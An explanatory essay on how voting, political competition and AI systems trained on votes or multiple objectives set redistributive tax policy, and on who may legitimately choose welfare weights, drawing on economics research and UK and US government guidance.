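Taking the median answer to a survey question gives everyone an equal say over one number. Elections also count people equally, but voters may choose the tax that pays them most instead of the one they consider fair. Economists have worked out which taxes such voters would choose, and AI researchers have trained systems to win votes instead of maximizing a welfare formula. Voting outcomes also imply welfare weights, which can be very unequal.

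### The median earner decides

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, model a vote on a tax system in which everyone pays the same share of their earnings and the government returns the revenue in equal grants. Voters care only about their own consumption and free time, and they know that a higher tax makes people work less.

The model builds on work from the 1970s by Thomas Romer and Kevin Roberts. Roberts showed that if taxes never change who earns more than whom, people with higher incomes prefer lower rates. The voter with the median income then decides the tax rate, because no other rate can win a majority against the one this voter prefers.

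Suppose average income is $100,000 and median income is $70,000. Raising the tax rate by one percentage point costs the median earner $700. It would add $1,000 to everyone's grant if nobody changed their behavior. But if the elasticity of taxable income is 0.25 and the tax rate is already about 55%, average earnings fall by about $550, which costs the government $300 per person. The grant then rises by only $700, so the median earner gains nothing from the increase.

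To write this generally, let *m* be median income divided by average income. For each dollar of average income, a small tax increase gains the median earner 1 − *m* and loses *e* × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) in revenue. Setting the two equal gives

*t* = (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m* + *e*)

With *m* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.25, the rate is 55%. Someone with no income would choose 80%, which raises the most revenue, and anyone with an above-average income would choose zero. Meltzer and Richard point out that nearly everyone would prefer a different rate from the one that wins.

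This formula has the same form as the earlier one for taxing workers, (1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g* + *e*). With a flat tax, *g* is the average of people's welfare weights, weighted by income. If a planner puts all the welfare weight on the median earner, *g* equals *m*, so the planner chooses the same tax as the election produces.

The table compares this tax with those of two other planners, for a society of three equally large groups whose earnings all have an elasticity of 0.25.

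| Incomes, as a percentage of the average | Rate that wins the vote | Rate at *γ* = 1 | Best rate for the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 70, 210 | 55% | 52% | 76% |
| 5, 70, 225 | 55% | 57% | 79% |
| 20, 100, 180 | 0% | 48% | 76% |

In the first row, the vote gives nearly the same result as the *γ* = 1 planner, but only by coincidence. In the second, the poorest group has lost three-quarters of its income, but the vote doesn't change. In the third, the middle group earns the average and votes for no redistribution, even though the poorest group is as poor as in the first row.

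### Voting on a whole schedule

Real tax systems have many rates, so majority votes can cycle, as in the earlier example of dividing $90,000. The flat tax avoids this. It also protects the poor, because the median earner can't raise their own grant without raising everyone else's.

The earlier formula for marginal rates suggests which schedule a selfish median earner would choose if free to pick any. Above the median, *G* is zero, so the rates raise as much revenue as possible. Below the median, *G* is greater than one, and the formula gives negative marginal rates. Total tax then falls as income rises toward the median, so the poorest pay more tax, or get a smaller grant, than the median earner. The schedule therefore redistributes from both the rich and the poor to the middle. Under simplifying assumptions about tastes, it would win a majority vote if the only alternatives were the schedules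 that other voters would selfishly choose.

The median voter also matters for reforms to an existing system. Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl (2021), in *Politically Feasible Reforms of Nonlinear Tax Systems*, prove a median voter theorem for "monotonic" reforms, in which the change in a person's tax steadily rises or falls with income. Suppose a reform raises taxes more, or cuts them less, the more someone earns. If the median earner gains, everyone poorer gains too, and together they form a majority. Past US reforms have mostly been monotonic. In *Towards politically feasible and welfare-improving tax reforms* (2020), the same economists predict that a series of such reforms would lower some marginal rates, even below zero.

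An AI planner limited to monotonic reforms with majority support would not cycle between policies as long as the same person remained the median earner, because every reform would benefit that person. But its reforms would still be chosen to suit the median earner.

### Parties that cannot predict votes

Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, explain how elections can settle on a policy even when parties can promise a different transfer to every group. In their model, voters care about their own consumption but also about other things, such as ideology and the candidates' personalities. The parties can't observe these other preferences exactly, so a slightly better offer to a group wins a few more of its votes instead of all of them. Without this uncertainty, the parties' promises would cycle as majority votes do.

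If a party promises a dollar to someone with consumption *c*, their utility rises by *u*′(*c*). Let *f* be how much one more unit of utility raises the chance that they vote for the party. The dollar then wins *f* × *u*′(*c*) votes on average. Each party moves money toward the groups where this product is highest until it is the same everywhere. Both parties end up promising the same transfers, which are also the ones a planner would choose if it maximized a sum of utilities with *f* as the Pareto weight.

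When selfish parties compete for the votes of selfish people, the result is utilitarian if every group is equally responsive to what the parties offer. Otherwise, competition favors groups with many swing voters. Suppose two equally large groups have logarithmic utility and an average of $50,000 per person to spend, and one group is twice as responsive. Its members get $66,667 each and the others get $33,333, regardless of who earned the money. Lindbeck and Weibull assume that taxes don't affect how much people earn. In one of their cases, the poor lean toward one party and the rich toward the other, and both parties favor middle earners so strongly that middle earners end up with the highest incomes after redistribution.

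Other traits can also raise a group's weight. The lecture notes *Political Economics II* (Persson, 2020) list high turnout, good information and an organized lobby. In *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics*, Heese (2020) lets voters decide how closely to follow politics and finds that their weights are proportional to how informed they are, so people who know little about a policy have almost no influence over it. Need enters these objectives only through *u*′(*c*), and a poor group that is loyal or badly informed can lose more from a low *f* than it gains from a high *u*′(*c*).

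### Does more inequality bring more redistribution?

According to the median voter formula, if median income falls from 70% to 60% of average income, the tax rate should rise from 55% to 62%. Most studies have not found such a pattern. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* uses data on US states from 1979 to 1991 and finds little sign that redistribution grew with inequality. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (Luo, 2021) also rejects the prediction.

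The source of the inequality may matter. In *Inequality and the Size of Government*, Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) argue that more inequality leads to larger government, as the standard model predicts, when incomes differ because of productivity, but to smaller government when they differ because of capital income, which is often hard to tax. Voters with below-average incomes may also want less redistribution than the model predicts because they expect to move up. And, as models of swing voters imply, elections may give weight to voters other than the median earner.

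### Does policy follow richer voters?

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey answers on 1,779 proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked which the government adopted within four years. He estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. When support differed by more than 10 percentage points between the poor and the affluent, adoption followed the views of the affluent and had almost no relation to those of the poor. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

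*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that looking only at policies on which groups disagree can produce this result even if both groups have equal influence, because of a statistical effect called Simpson's paradox. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

| Type of proposal | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
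|---|---|---|
| Affluent like it more | 30% | 35% |
| Affluent like it more | 50% | 45% |
| Poor like it more | 50% | 25% |
| Poor like it more | 70% | 35% |

Within each type of proposal, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. But if a researcher pools the four proposals, the average chance is 35% at every level of support, so the poor seem to have no influence.

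When Enns allowed for the difference between the two types, the estimated influence of the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and that of the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. These estimates don't prove equal influence, because the groups' opinions are so similar that the corrected method found both groups mattered even in simulations where only one did. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show whose preferences count. The data do show that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, and the estimated influence of the public is not statistically different from that of business lobbies.

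Even after the correction, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to be adopted. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (Gelman, 2026), a published exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman says this sounds close to what people already took from Gilens's work. Enns doubts that this gives the affluent an advantage. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, and a better chance of passing hardly helps the affluent when most of them oppose the cut. Gelman and Enns agree that little can be learned about the very rich from the data. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers could earn together.

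Evidence from other studies is mixed. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. The rich appeared better represented than the poor in about two-thirds of comparisons, and the poor appeared better represented in 12%. The probability of finding that policy follows the rich and moves against the poor was 59% in models that included several income groups at once and 8% in models that treated each group separately. In one study they report, middle-income people and the rich took opposite sides on only about one policy in ten, and the rich won 53% of those disputes.

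If income groups mostly agree, people can get what they want without having influence. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, rejects this as a substitute for political equality. Enns replies in *Reconsidering the Middle* that giving middle-income Americans the same success rate as the affluent on disputed policies would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. But interests are likely to diverge most over redistribution, so even a small number of disputed policies could include the ones that matter for taxes. Politicians may therefore give high earners extra influence, as Capozza and Srinivasan suggest, but this is unproven.

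### An AI trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used votes as the objective. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, had groups of four play an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal number between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among them.

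Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three others. An "egalitarian" rule splits the fund equally. A "libertarian" rule returns each player's own contribution plus the 60% growth on it. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the share of their coins they put in, so a player who gives 4 out of 4 gets twice as much as one who gives 5 out of 10. The table shows example payouts when the players put in 13 coins and the fund grows to 20.8.

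| Player | Coins put in | Egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player | 5 of 10 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Each of two generous poorer players | 4 of 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Poorer player who gives nothing | 0 of 4 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |

To train the AI, the team first recorded people playing and built neural networks that imitated their play and votes. A reinforcement-learning system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added their data and repeated the process. In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a bonus game. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

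| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximize their own return | 57.2% |
| People trained for an hour to divide the fund and paid for each vote | 63.3% |

The liberal egalitarian rule was the hardest for the AI's rule to beat. In the games where players started with the most unequal numbers of coins, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the vote against it, which is not reliably different from a tie.

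The AI's rule was close to liberal egalitarian, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. This resembles the idea that society should compensate for bad luck but not for choices, since chance decided who got 10 coins. However, the rule used the number of coins each player had available to contribute, while a tax authority can't observe earning ability.

The training objective also resembles that of the parties in Lindbeck and Weibull's model, which maximize the votes they expect to win. It rewards a system for favoring the players whose votes respond most to a better payout, and the weights the system gives them depend on how well the simulated voters match real ones.

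### Elections among simulated workers

In one variant of the LLM Economist, simulated workers vote every tax year on who will set the taxes, and the candidates write platforms to persuade them. In its notes, one candidate proposes cutting the middle rates and slightly raising the rate at the very top, with the aim of "sounding fair to the median voter".

With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept their utility at around 8,000, while the third's was about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses". With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy. Karten and colleagues suggest that this turnover can sometimes beat a fixed tax because more policies are tried.

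These results come from one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they are weak evidence about how human voters would behave. A 25% gap also doesn't prove exploitation unless we know how the third worker would have done under an unelected planner. But the gap does show that an objective based on votes can leave a lasting minority behind without anyone programming the system to do so.

### Is a popular rule fair to the minority?

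Koster and colleagues argue that training on votes spares researchers from choosing an objective. They acknowledge that this training could favor a majority at a minority's expense, but consider the risk less serious in their game because poorer players outnumber the rich one, as poorer people outnumber the rich in real economies.

A vote share doesn't show how the rich minority voted. One player in four is rich, so the AI's rule could get 66.2% of the votes even if every rich player opposed it, as long as 88% of the others were in favor. To get 54.5% the same way, it would need 73% of the others. Koster and colleagues plot the votes of rich and poorer players separately, which is a sensible check for any system trained this way.

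The rich player's main protection was the ability to stop contributing. The rule trained on self-interested simulated players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. Real rich players soon stopped putting coins in, everyone ended up worse off, and the rule lost the vote. A minority has this protection only if the majority needs something from it, and people who can't work have little to withhold. In the game, everyone could put in half their coins, so only players who chose not to received almost nothing. A similar rule in a real economy would also leave people who are too ill to work with almost nothing, and it might still win the vote easily if they were few.

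Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, much as laws protect them in democracies. Someone would then have to decide how much a minority's loss should count against a majority's gain, which is again a choice of welfare weights. That weight can't be derived from the vote total, which doesn't record how much anyone gains or loses. A tax change that gives 99 people $10 each wins by 99 votes to 1 whether it costs the remaining person $5 or $5,000.

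## Can the designer offer a range of policies instead of one answer?

Every AI tax designer described so far searches for the best policy under one score. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) likewise simulates a government that sets income, wealth and consumption taxes to maximize production multiplied by (one minus the Gini index). A designer who doesn't want to fix the weights could instead compute many schedules and discard any schedule if another does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The remaining schedules form the Pareto frontier, and someone else can choose among them.

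### Computing a frontier

Take four tax schedules and two goals, average income and equality (one minus the Gini index).

| Schedule | Average income | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | 0.50 |
| B | $55,000 | 0.56 |
| C | $50,000 | 0.70 |
| D | $48,000 | 0.60 |

C beats D on both goals, so the frontier consists of A, B and C.

The most common method gives each goal a weight, finds the policy with the highest weighted sum, and repeats this with other weights. A wins if 0.01 of equality counts for less than $500 of average income, and C wins if it counts for more. At exactly $500, A and C tie at 85,000 and B scores 83,000. The method therefore never selects B, although no other schedule beats it on both goals.

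On a graph, B lies below the straight line from A to C, where the frontier bends inward. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such points "unsupported". If the whole frontier bends inward, weighted sums find only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that if the set of achievable outcomes has no inward bends, each point on the frontier can be found with some choice of weights. The earlier result that every efficient tax schedule maximizes some weighted sum of utilities depends on a condition of this kind.

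Another method sets a minimum for one goal and maximizes the other. For example, among schedules with equality of at least 0.55, B has the highest average income. Varying the minimum traces the whole frontier, including any parts that bend inward. In a simple model, the designer may not need to search. In *Tax Salience* (2026), for instance, a higher tax rate always brings more equality, so each rate gives one point on the curve.

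The newest method trains a single neural network that takes the desired outcome as an input. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) describes how it learns. After each simulated run, the program stores the actions and the result for each goal, and the network is trained to predict the actions from the results. The program then sets a target slightly better than one of the best results so far, stores the outcome of the new run, and repeats. The trained network can produce many policies on request. Language models can work in a similar way. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) finds that a single model given its priorities in the prompt reaches a frontier comparable to that of models trained separately for each set of priorities.

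### Menus for climate, health and transport policy

The most detailed recent examples are about policies other than taxes. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called JUSTICE. In it, 12 world regions decide each year from 2015 to 2300 how much to save and how far to cut emissions. They trained the regions' policies with 100 different weightings of global output against temperature and ended up with 22 policies on the frontier. One near the middle does slightly better on both goals than the single answer from RICE50+, an established model that maximizes one welfare function. Because the method uses weighted sums, it may miss good policies where the frontier bends inward.

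Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, trained one network to control simulated epidemics through closures, vaccination and quarantine. When the goal was to keep infections below their starting level with as little intervention as possible, the network applied moderate measures throughout. When the goal was to suppress the disease quickly, it began with harsh measures and then relaxed them. When only the economy mattered, it did nothing, and infections and deaths rose several times higher. Chen and Zilka calculated economic cost from the strictness of the measures without calibrating it to real costs, so a health minister could see which policy costs more but not how much it costs to prevent an infection.

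A full frontier can also contain policies that nobody with a recognizable view of welfare would favor. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of policies instead. For every value of inequality aversion *ε* in the standard formula, from utilitarian to maximin, at least one policy in the set must score close to the best possible. They tested this on data from an Indian charity that decides which mothers in its health program should get a call from a health worker. A single policy scored at least 92% of the maximum at every *ε*, and two policies raised this to 98%. In a simulation of disaster relief, one policy guaranteed only 71%, and it took four to exceed 99%.

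When one policy does well at every *ε*, people who disagree about *ε* have less reason to argue. But these percentages compare each policy only with others that Kim and colleagues had already trained. Two policies with similar scores can also help different people.

### What can a designer settle without weights?

A menu of policies should exclude any tax schedule that could be reformed to make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Pareto Efficient Income Taxation* (Werning, 2007) derives a test for such schedules in Mirrlees's model, and the test doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. A reform that leaves nobody worse off cannot raise the tax at any income that people would choose after it, because those people would have been better off under the old schedule. It must also bring in at least as much revenue, so it has to be a tax cut that pays for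 itself.

Such a cut is most likely to exist where the number of people falls quickly as income rises. Suppose the marginal tax rate is 50%, and 30 people earn $98,000, 25 earn $100,000 and 20 earn $102,000. The government cuts the tax by $100 for anyone who earns exactly $100,000, and everyone in the other two groups finds it worthwhile to change their earnings to that amount. The 30 people who earned less each pay $900 more in tax, the 25 who already earned $100,000 each pay $100 less, and the 20 who earned more each pay $1,100 less. Everyone is better off and revenue rises by $2,500. If there had been 25 people at each income, the government would have lost $7,500.

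The test sets an upper limit on the tax rate for the highest incomes. If losing a fixed sum does not change how much people work, the limit is the rate that raises the most revenue, 73% in the earlier table. If people work more to make up for lost income, the limit is higher. With *a* at 2 and *e* at 0.5, Werning's formula gives a limit of 50% without this effect and 75% with logarithmic utility.

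Any lower top rate passes the test, so the test narrows the range of policies but doesn't select one. Werning finds that the sets of efficient and inefficient schedules are both large, and that even a flat tax can be efficient. In effect, the test checks that none of the inverse-optimum weights is negative, so it also depends on the assumed elasticity. In a tentative application to US tax returns from 1987 to 1990, which simplified the tax code to a flat 30%, the system failed at middle and high incomes under an elasticity of 1. It passed under an elasticity of 0.5 and logarithmic utility. *On the Efficiency of Equal Sacrifice Income Tax Schedules* applies the test to equal-sacrifice taxes and finds them inefficient only at very high incomes.

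*Pareto improving tax reforms* (2022) turns the idea into a test for specific reforms. Suppose that taking one more dollar from everyone earning above $20,000 would raise $300 after people adjust their work, while taking it from everyone earning above $30,000 would raise $320. The government can then cut taxes by a dollar for everyone above $20,000 and raise them by a dollar for everyone above $30,000. People in between gain a dollar, nobody pays more, and revenue rises by $20. The US tax credit for low earners follows this pattern, growing with earnings and then shrinking, and the paper applies the test to its introduction in 1975. *Generalized Production Efficiency* (Jacquet and Lehmann, 2025) shows that the test for such reforms stays the same when taxes also change wages.

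A second result lets a designer compare some income distributions without choosing a level of inequality aversion. In this table, three people share $90,000 under each schedule. The table also shows the running total of their incomes, starting with the poorest person, in thousands of dollars.

| Schedule | Incomes | Poorest person | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 60 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
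| 2 | 10, 40, 40 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 3 | 20, 20, 50 | 20 | 40 | 90 |

A Lorenz curve plots these running totals as shares of all income. Atkinson (1970) proved in *On the measurement of inequality* that if two distributions have the same average, all inequality-averse objectives rank them the same way exactly when their curves do not cross. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier (Aaberge et al., 2017). Schedule 1 never has a higher running total than either of the others, so no inequality-averse planner prefers it.

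The curves for schedules 2 and 3 cross, and different objectives rank the two schedules differently. A maximin planner prefers schedule 3. A planner that minimizes the poverty gap with a poverty line of $40,000 prefers schedule 2, because the total shortfall is $30,000 under schedule 2 and $40,000 under schedule 3. *More on the Measurement of Inequality* (Atkinson 2008, written in 1973) examines such cases. If moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one a given number of dollars below them matters more the poorer they both are, schedule 3 is better. The standard formula has this property at every *γ* above zero.

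These rankings are based only on incomes, so they leave out how hard people worked. They can also be misleading when prices change. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) construct an economy in which a more unequal distribution of income raises welfare because of its effect on prices. A planner that simulates trade, as the AI Economist's does, would need to account for this effect.

### Is the menu neutral?

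A designer that offers a range of policies still chooses the goals. Schedules 2 and 3 have the same average income and the same Gini index, so they appear as the same point on a graph of income against equality. The graph wouldn't show an official that the poorest person has twice as much under one schedule as under the other. The Gini index and total income both have welfare weights built in, and offering a range of trade-offs between the two measures doesn't remove those weights.

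Leaving out a goal can be worse. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) simulates a society with consumption and trade taxes and searches for the best policy under one goal at a time. The policy chosen to maximize survival gave a Gini index of 0.39 and a survival rate of 13%. The policy chosen to minimize the Gini index lowered it to 0.16, but only 1% survived. If the menu left out survival as a goal, the second policy would look like the egalitarian option. Biswas and colleagues did not make equality a goal. They measured inequality in emissions between regions afterwards and acknowledge that fair policy design needs separate goals for equity.

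Adding goals makes the menu harder to use. Michailidis and colleagues had a program plan a transport line through the Chinese city of Xi'an, with neighborhoods grouped by house price and a separate goal for each group. The ordinary method produced fewer than ten policies for up to three groups but more than sixty for ten groups, which is also too many groups to plot on a graph with one axis each. When they compared policies by running totals instead, as in the Lorenz table, the menu stayed below ten policies.

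That shorter menu rests on the value judgment that all groups count alike and more equal outcomes are better. It can still include very unequal outcomes. If one policy gives two groups 8 and 0 and another gives them 3 and 4, both stay on the menu because the first has the larger total. Michailidis and colleagues add a parameter that relaxes the preference for equality, but someone has to choose its value.

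The set of options offered also influences what people pick. In 1992 Simonson and Tversky proposed that an option becomes more attractive when it lies in the middle of a set, an effect they called extremeness aversion. Ekström (2018), in *The (Un)compromise Effect*, found support for this outside the laboratory by varying the suggested donations in letters to 63,494 people. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 participants in which people given more options chose more extreme ones.

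These are mostly consumer choices, and officials who study a tax reform for months may be less susceptible. Still, a designer who offers *γ* values of 0, 0.5 and 1 puts 0.5 in the middle, while one who offers 0.5, 1 and 2 puts 1 there. At 0.5, taking a dollar from the person with $80,000 is justified only if at least 50 cents reaches the person with $20,000. At 1, 25 cents is enough. Labels may have a similar effect, and Biswas and colleagues call one of their 22 policies the "Compromise Policy". *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) discusses decoys, options that make another option more popular by comparison. A designer who offers only policies on the frontier cannot manipulate the choice with a decoy that is worse than its neighbor on every goal.

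The best argument for a menu is that it shows how much of one value must be given up to gain more of another. In the first example, moving from A to B lowers average income by $5,000 and raises equality by 0.06, while moving from B to C lowers income by the same amount and raises equality by 0.14. Someone must still pick a point, but an official who picks A after seeing these figures has openly turned down the trade, and voters can ask why. If a program had returned only A, the official could have presented it as the optimum. Software can show this information to more people. *The Public Policy Preference Calculator (TriplePC)* (2025) describes a simulator of welfare policies with a public interface that reports both health and economic effects.

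The trade-offs shown in a menu of policies are only as reliable as the simulation that produced them. In Saez's results, raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the maximin grant from 55% to 42% of average income. A menu based on the lower elasticity would overstate the grant the government could pay if the higher one were correct. A designer can address this by drawing a separate frontier for each plausible elasticity.

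## Who may legitimately set the weights?

If an AI system offers a menu of tax schedules, someone must still choose from it. The main candidates are a legislature, an expert agency, a citizens' assembly, voters in a referendum, and the system's developer, whose default stands if nobody else acts. The UK and the United States provide some evidence, because both governments wrote welfare weights into official guidance. The UK still uses its weights, while the United States ordered the withdrawal of its own within 15 months.

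### Fair procedures and good results

A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it still have good reason to accept it. Political theorists disagree about where that reason comes from. Thomas Christiano argues that when people disagree about justice, giving each an equal say is the way to treat them publicly as equals. Richard Arneson answers that a procedure is only a tool, and we should use whichever one produces the best results.

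David Estlund takes a position in between. Tossing a coin between two tax schedules would give everyone's view equal influence, but few people would accept it as a way to set taxes. Estlund concludes that a procedure must also do better than chance at finding good answers, and that people with different outlooks must be able to see that it does.

Welfare weights are hard to judge by their results because people disagree about what a good result is. Some choices are clearly bad, such as a negative weight that makes the rich worse off and helps nobody. But there is no agreed test for whether a *γ* of 0.5 or 1 is right, so the legitimacy of that choice depends more on the procedure used to make it.

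Five standards cover both sides of this debate. The people who will live under the taxes should have authorized whoever sets the weights, and should hear reasons they can examine. The procedure should protect groups too small to win a vote. Whoever sets the weights should understand the consequences, and people should be able to reverse the choice.

### Two governments that published a number

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* explains how UK officials should compare the costs and benefits of proposals. It is mandatory for significant public spending, and officials can also apply its principles to taxes. To find a group's welfare weight, they adjust incomes for household size, divide the national median income by the group's median income, and raise the result to the power of 1.3. Weights are optional, but officials who use them must also show the unweighted figures.

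The US guidance, Circular A-4, tells federal agencies how to analyze regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, revised it in 2023 and let agencies use the same kind of formula with an exponent of 1.4.

The exponent is the *γ* of the earlier formula, applied to income instead of consumption. The last column of this table shows how much must reach households with half the median income to justify taking 100 from households at the median.

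| Guidance | Exponent | Weight at half the median income | Weight at twice the median | Least that must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, restored in 2025 | none | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| UK, for comparing present and future | 1.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 50 |
| UK, for comparing people today | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 41 |
| US, 2023 version | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 38 |

A rule that took $100 from median households and gave $60 to poorer ones would therefore pass under the 2023 US weights but fail under the guidance before and after them.

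The UK has two rows because the Treasury uses a lower exponent when it discounts future benefits to allow for rising incomes. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for how fast the value of an extra pound falls as incomes rise, and adopts 1.0. Using 1.3 for discounting as well would raise the standard discount rate from 3.5% to 4.1%, and £100 of benefits in 30 years would be worth £30 today instead of £36. Neither document explains the difference, though the Treasury may have a good reason for it.

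### How the American weights came and went

OMB published a draft in April 2023, invited public comments and asked outside experts to review it. One reviewer, the economist Kip Viscusi, advised OMB to abandon the weights. Another, Glenn Blomquist, argues in *Advice on Guidance* that the main estimates should use market values and that effects on different groups should be shown separately for decision-makers to weigh. OMB kept the weights as an option.

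OMB issued the final text of its revised circular on November 9, 2023, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023). The circular was to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and most other final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an order directing OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version.

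The order explains at length why regulation costs too much but doesn't mention welfare weights, so it changed the official value of a poor person's dollar without giving a reason. OMB's process had been far more open, with a draft, comments and a published reply. Both decisions rested on the authority of an elected president and Congress voted on neither, so a new president can easily remove weights that a predecessor's staff introduced.

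Being able to reverse the weights is an advantage if they were a mistake. But frequent reversals would be harmful, because people decide where to live, what to study and how much to save partly based on the taxes they expect.

### Can experts find the right number?

The Green Book describes its value of 1.3 as an estimate from international evidence, but Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that such a value cannot be measured without strong assumptions. He reviews the main methods, and each one assumes something that the data cannot confirm.

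One method compares what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If a rich person would pay ten times as much as a poor one, a dollar seems to matter a tenth as much to the rich person. But this follows only if the same reduction in risk adds equally to both people's wellbeing.

A second method uses surveys of life satisfaction. The 1.3 in the Treasury's list comes from a 2008 study of this kind by Richard Layard and colleagues. The method assumes that a step from 4 to 5 on the satisfaction scale is as large as a step from 7 to 8, and that steps are the same size for everyone. Other economists look at how people handle risk or spread their spending over time. Hammitt objects that such choices show which option a person prefers but not by how much. Existing tax schedules don't help either, because they reflect the value society puts on people's gains as well as what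 money does for them.

Hammitt concludes that someone must choose the weights by judgment. Evidence, such as a survey he mentions that asked 200 economic experts for their weights, can inform that judgment but cannot show that it is correct. This weakens the case for leaving the weights to an agency. Its economists know more than other people about incomes and responses to taxes, but they can't infer from this how much priority the poor should have.

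Hammitt thinks that, at the same income, older people should probably have lower weights. They have fewer years left to spend money in, and some philosophers argue that someone who has already had a long life has a weaker claim to help. In a survey of 2,000 French residents that he cites, about half would give a life-extending treatment to the younger of two patients, a third would treat the two equally, and a fifth would choose the older one. An agency that built the most common answer into a tax planner would be giving a pensioner's dollar less weight on the basis of a view that divides the public.

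### Comparing the candidates

| Who sets the weights | Authorization | Public reasons | Protection of minorities | Competence | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected, and already sets taxes | Debates in public, but members can vote without giving reasons | Constitutional limits, enforced by courts | Can call on experts | Ordinary vote |
| Expert agency | Indirect, through elected officials | Can publish its methods and answer comments | Depends on its instructions | Strong on facts | Quick, sometimes a single order |
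| Citizens' assembly | Drawn by lot, so nobody voted for the members | Members must explain themselves to each other | Small groups may have no member | Can study one question for months | Needs another body once it has dissolved |
| Referendum | Direct | Voters need not give any | Weak | Little time for detail | Often takes another referendum |
| Developer | None from the public | Only if it chooses to publish them | Only if it chooses to | Strong on the software | Easy for anyone who controls the code |

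The legislature has the best claim to set the weights, mainly because it already has the authority to tax and can correct its own mistakes. It has the same weaknesses as any elected body, including the influence of the median earner and organized lobbies.

A citizens' assembly is less exposed than a legislature to lobbying and electoral pressure. But if 100 members are drawn at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of getting no seat. Assemblies also depend on others to carry out their proposals. In 2020, a French assembly of 150 people produced 149 proposals on climate policy, and President Emmanuel Macron immediately rejected three, including a 4% levy on dividends. An assembly therefore seems better suited to advising a legislature than to replacing it.

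Referendums can settle a tax question for decades. In 1978 California's voters passed Proposition 13, which capped property taxes at about 1% of assessed value and required a two-thirds majority in the legislature to raise state taxes. Both rules still apply, although most of today's voters had no part in the decision. Another problem with a referendum on *γ* would be that few voters could work out which taxes would follow from it.

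The legislature could choose the weights and leave the facts to an agency, but the agency would still influence the tax, because a higher estimate of the elasticity of taxable income can lower the top rate as much as a higher weight on the rich would. Legislators who want to control the result have to see the tax rates under several elasticities, as well as the weights.

### When the developer's default stands

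Zheng and colleagues list the designer's freedom to choose any policy objective as an advantage of the AI Economist. That freedom does no harm in their research, and they state that their results are not meant for real-world use. But if a finance ministry installed a commercial version, that freedom would give a private company a say in redistribution.

Officials might not notice the welfare weights implied by a planner's default objective. Equality times productivity, for example, gives the richest person no weight, but the code would contain only a Gini index and a total. A busy ministry would probably keep the default.

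Zheng and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately manipulate a future, larger version of the system to increase inequality and then hide that choice behind the AI's results. An official who wanted lower taxes on the rich would only need to raise the assumed elasticity or choose an objective that counts only total income, then present the tax schedule as the computer's optimal result.

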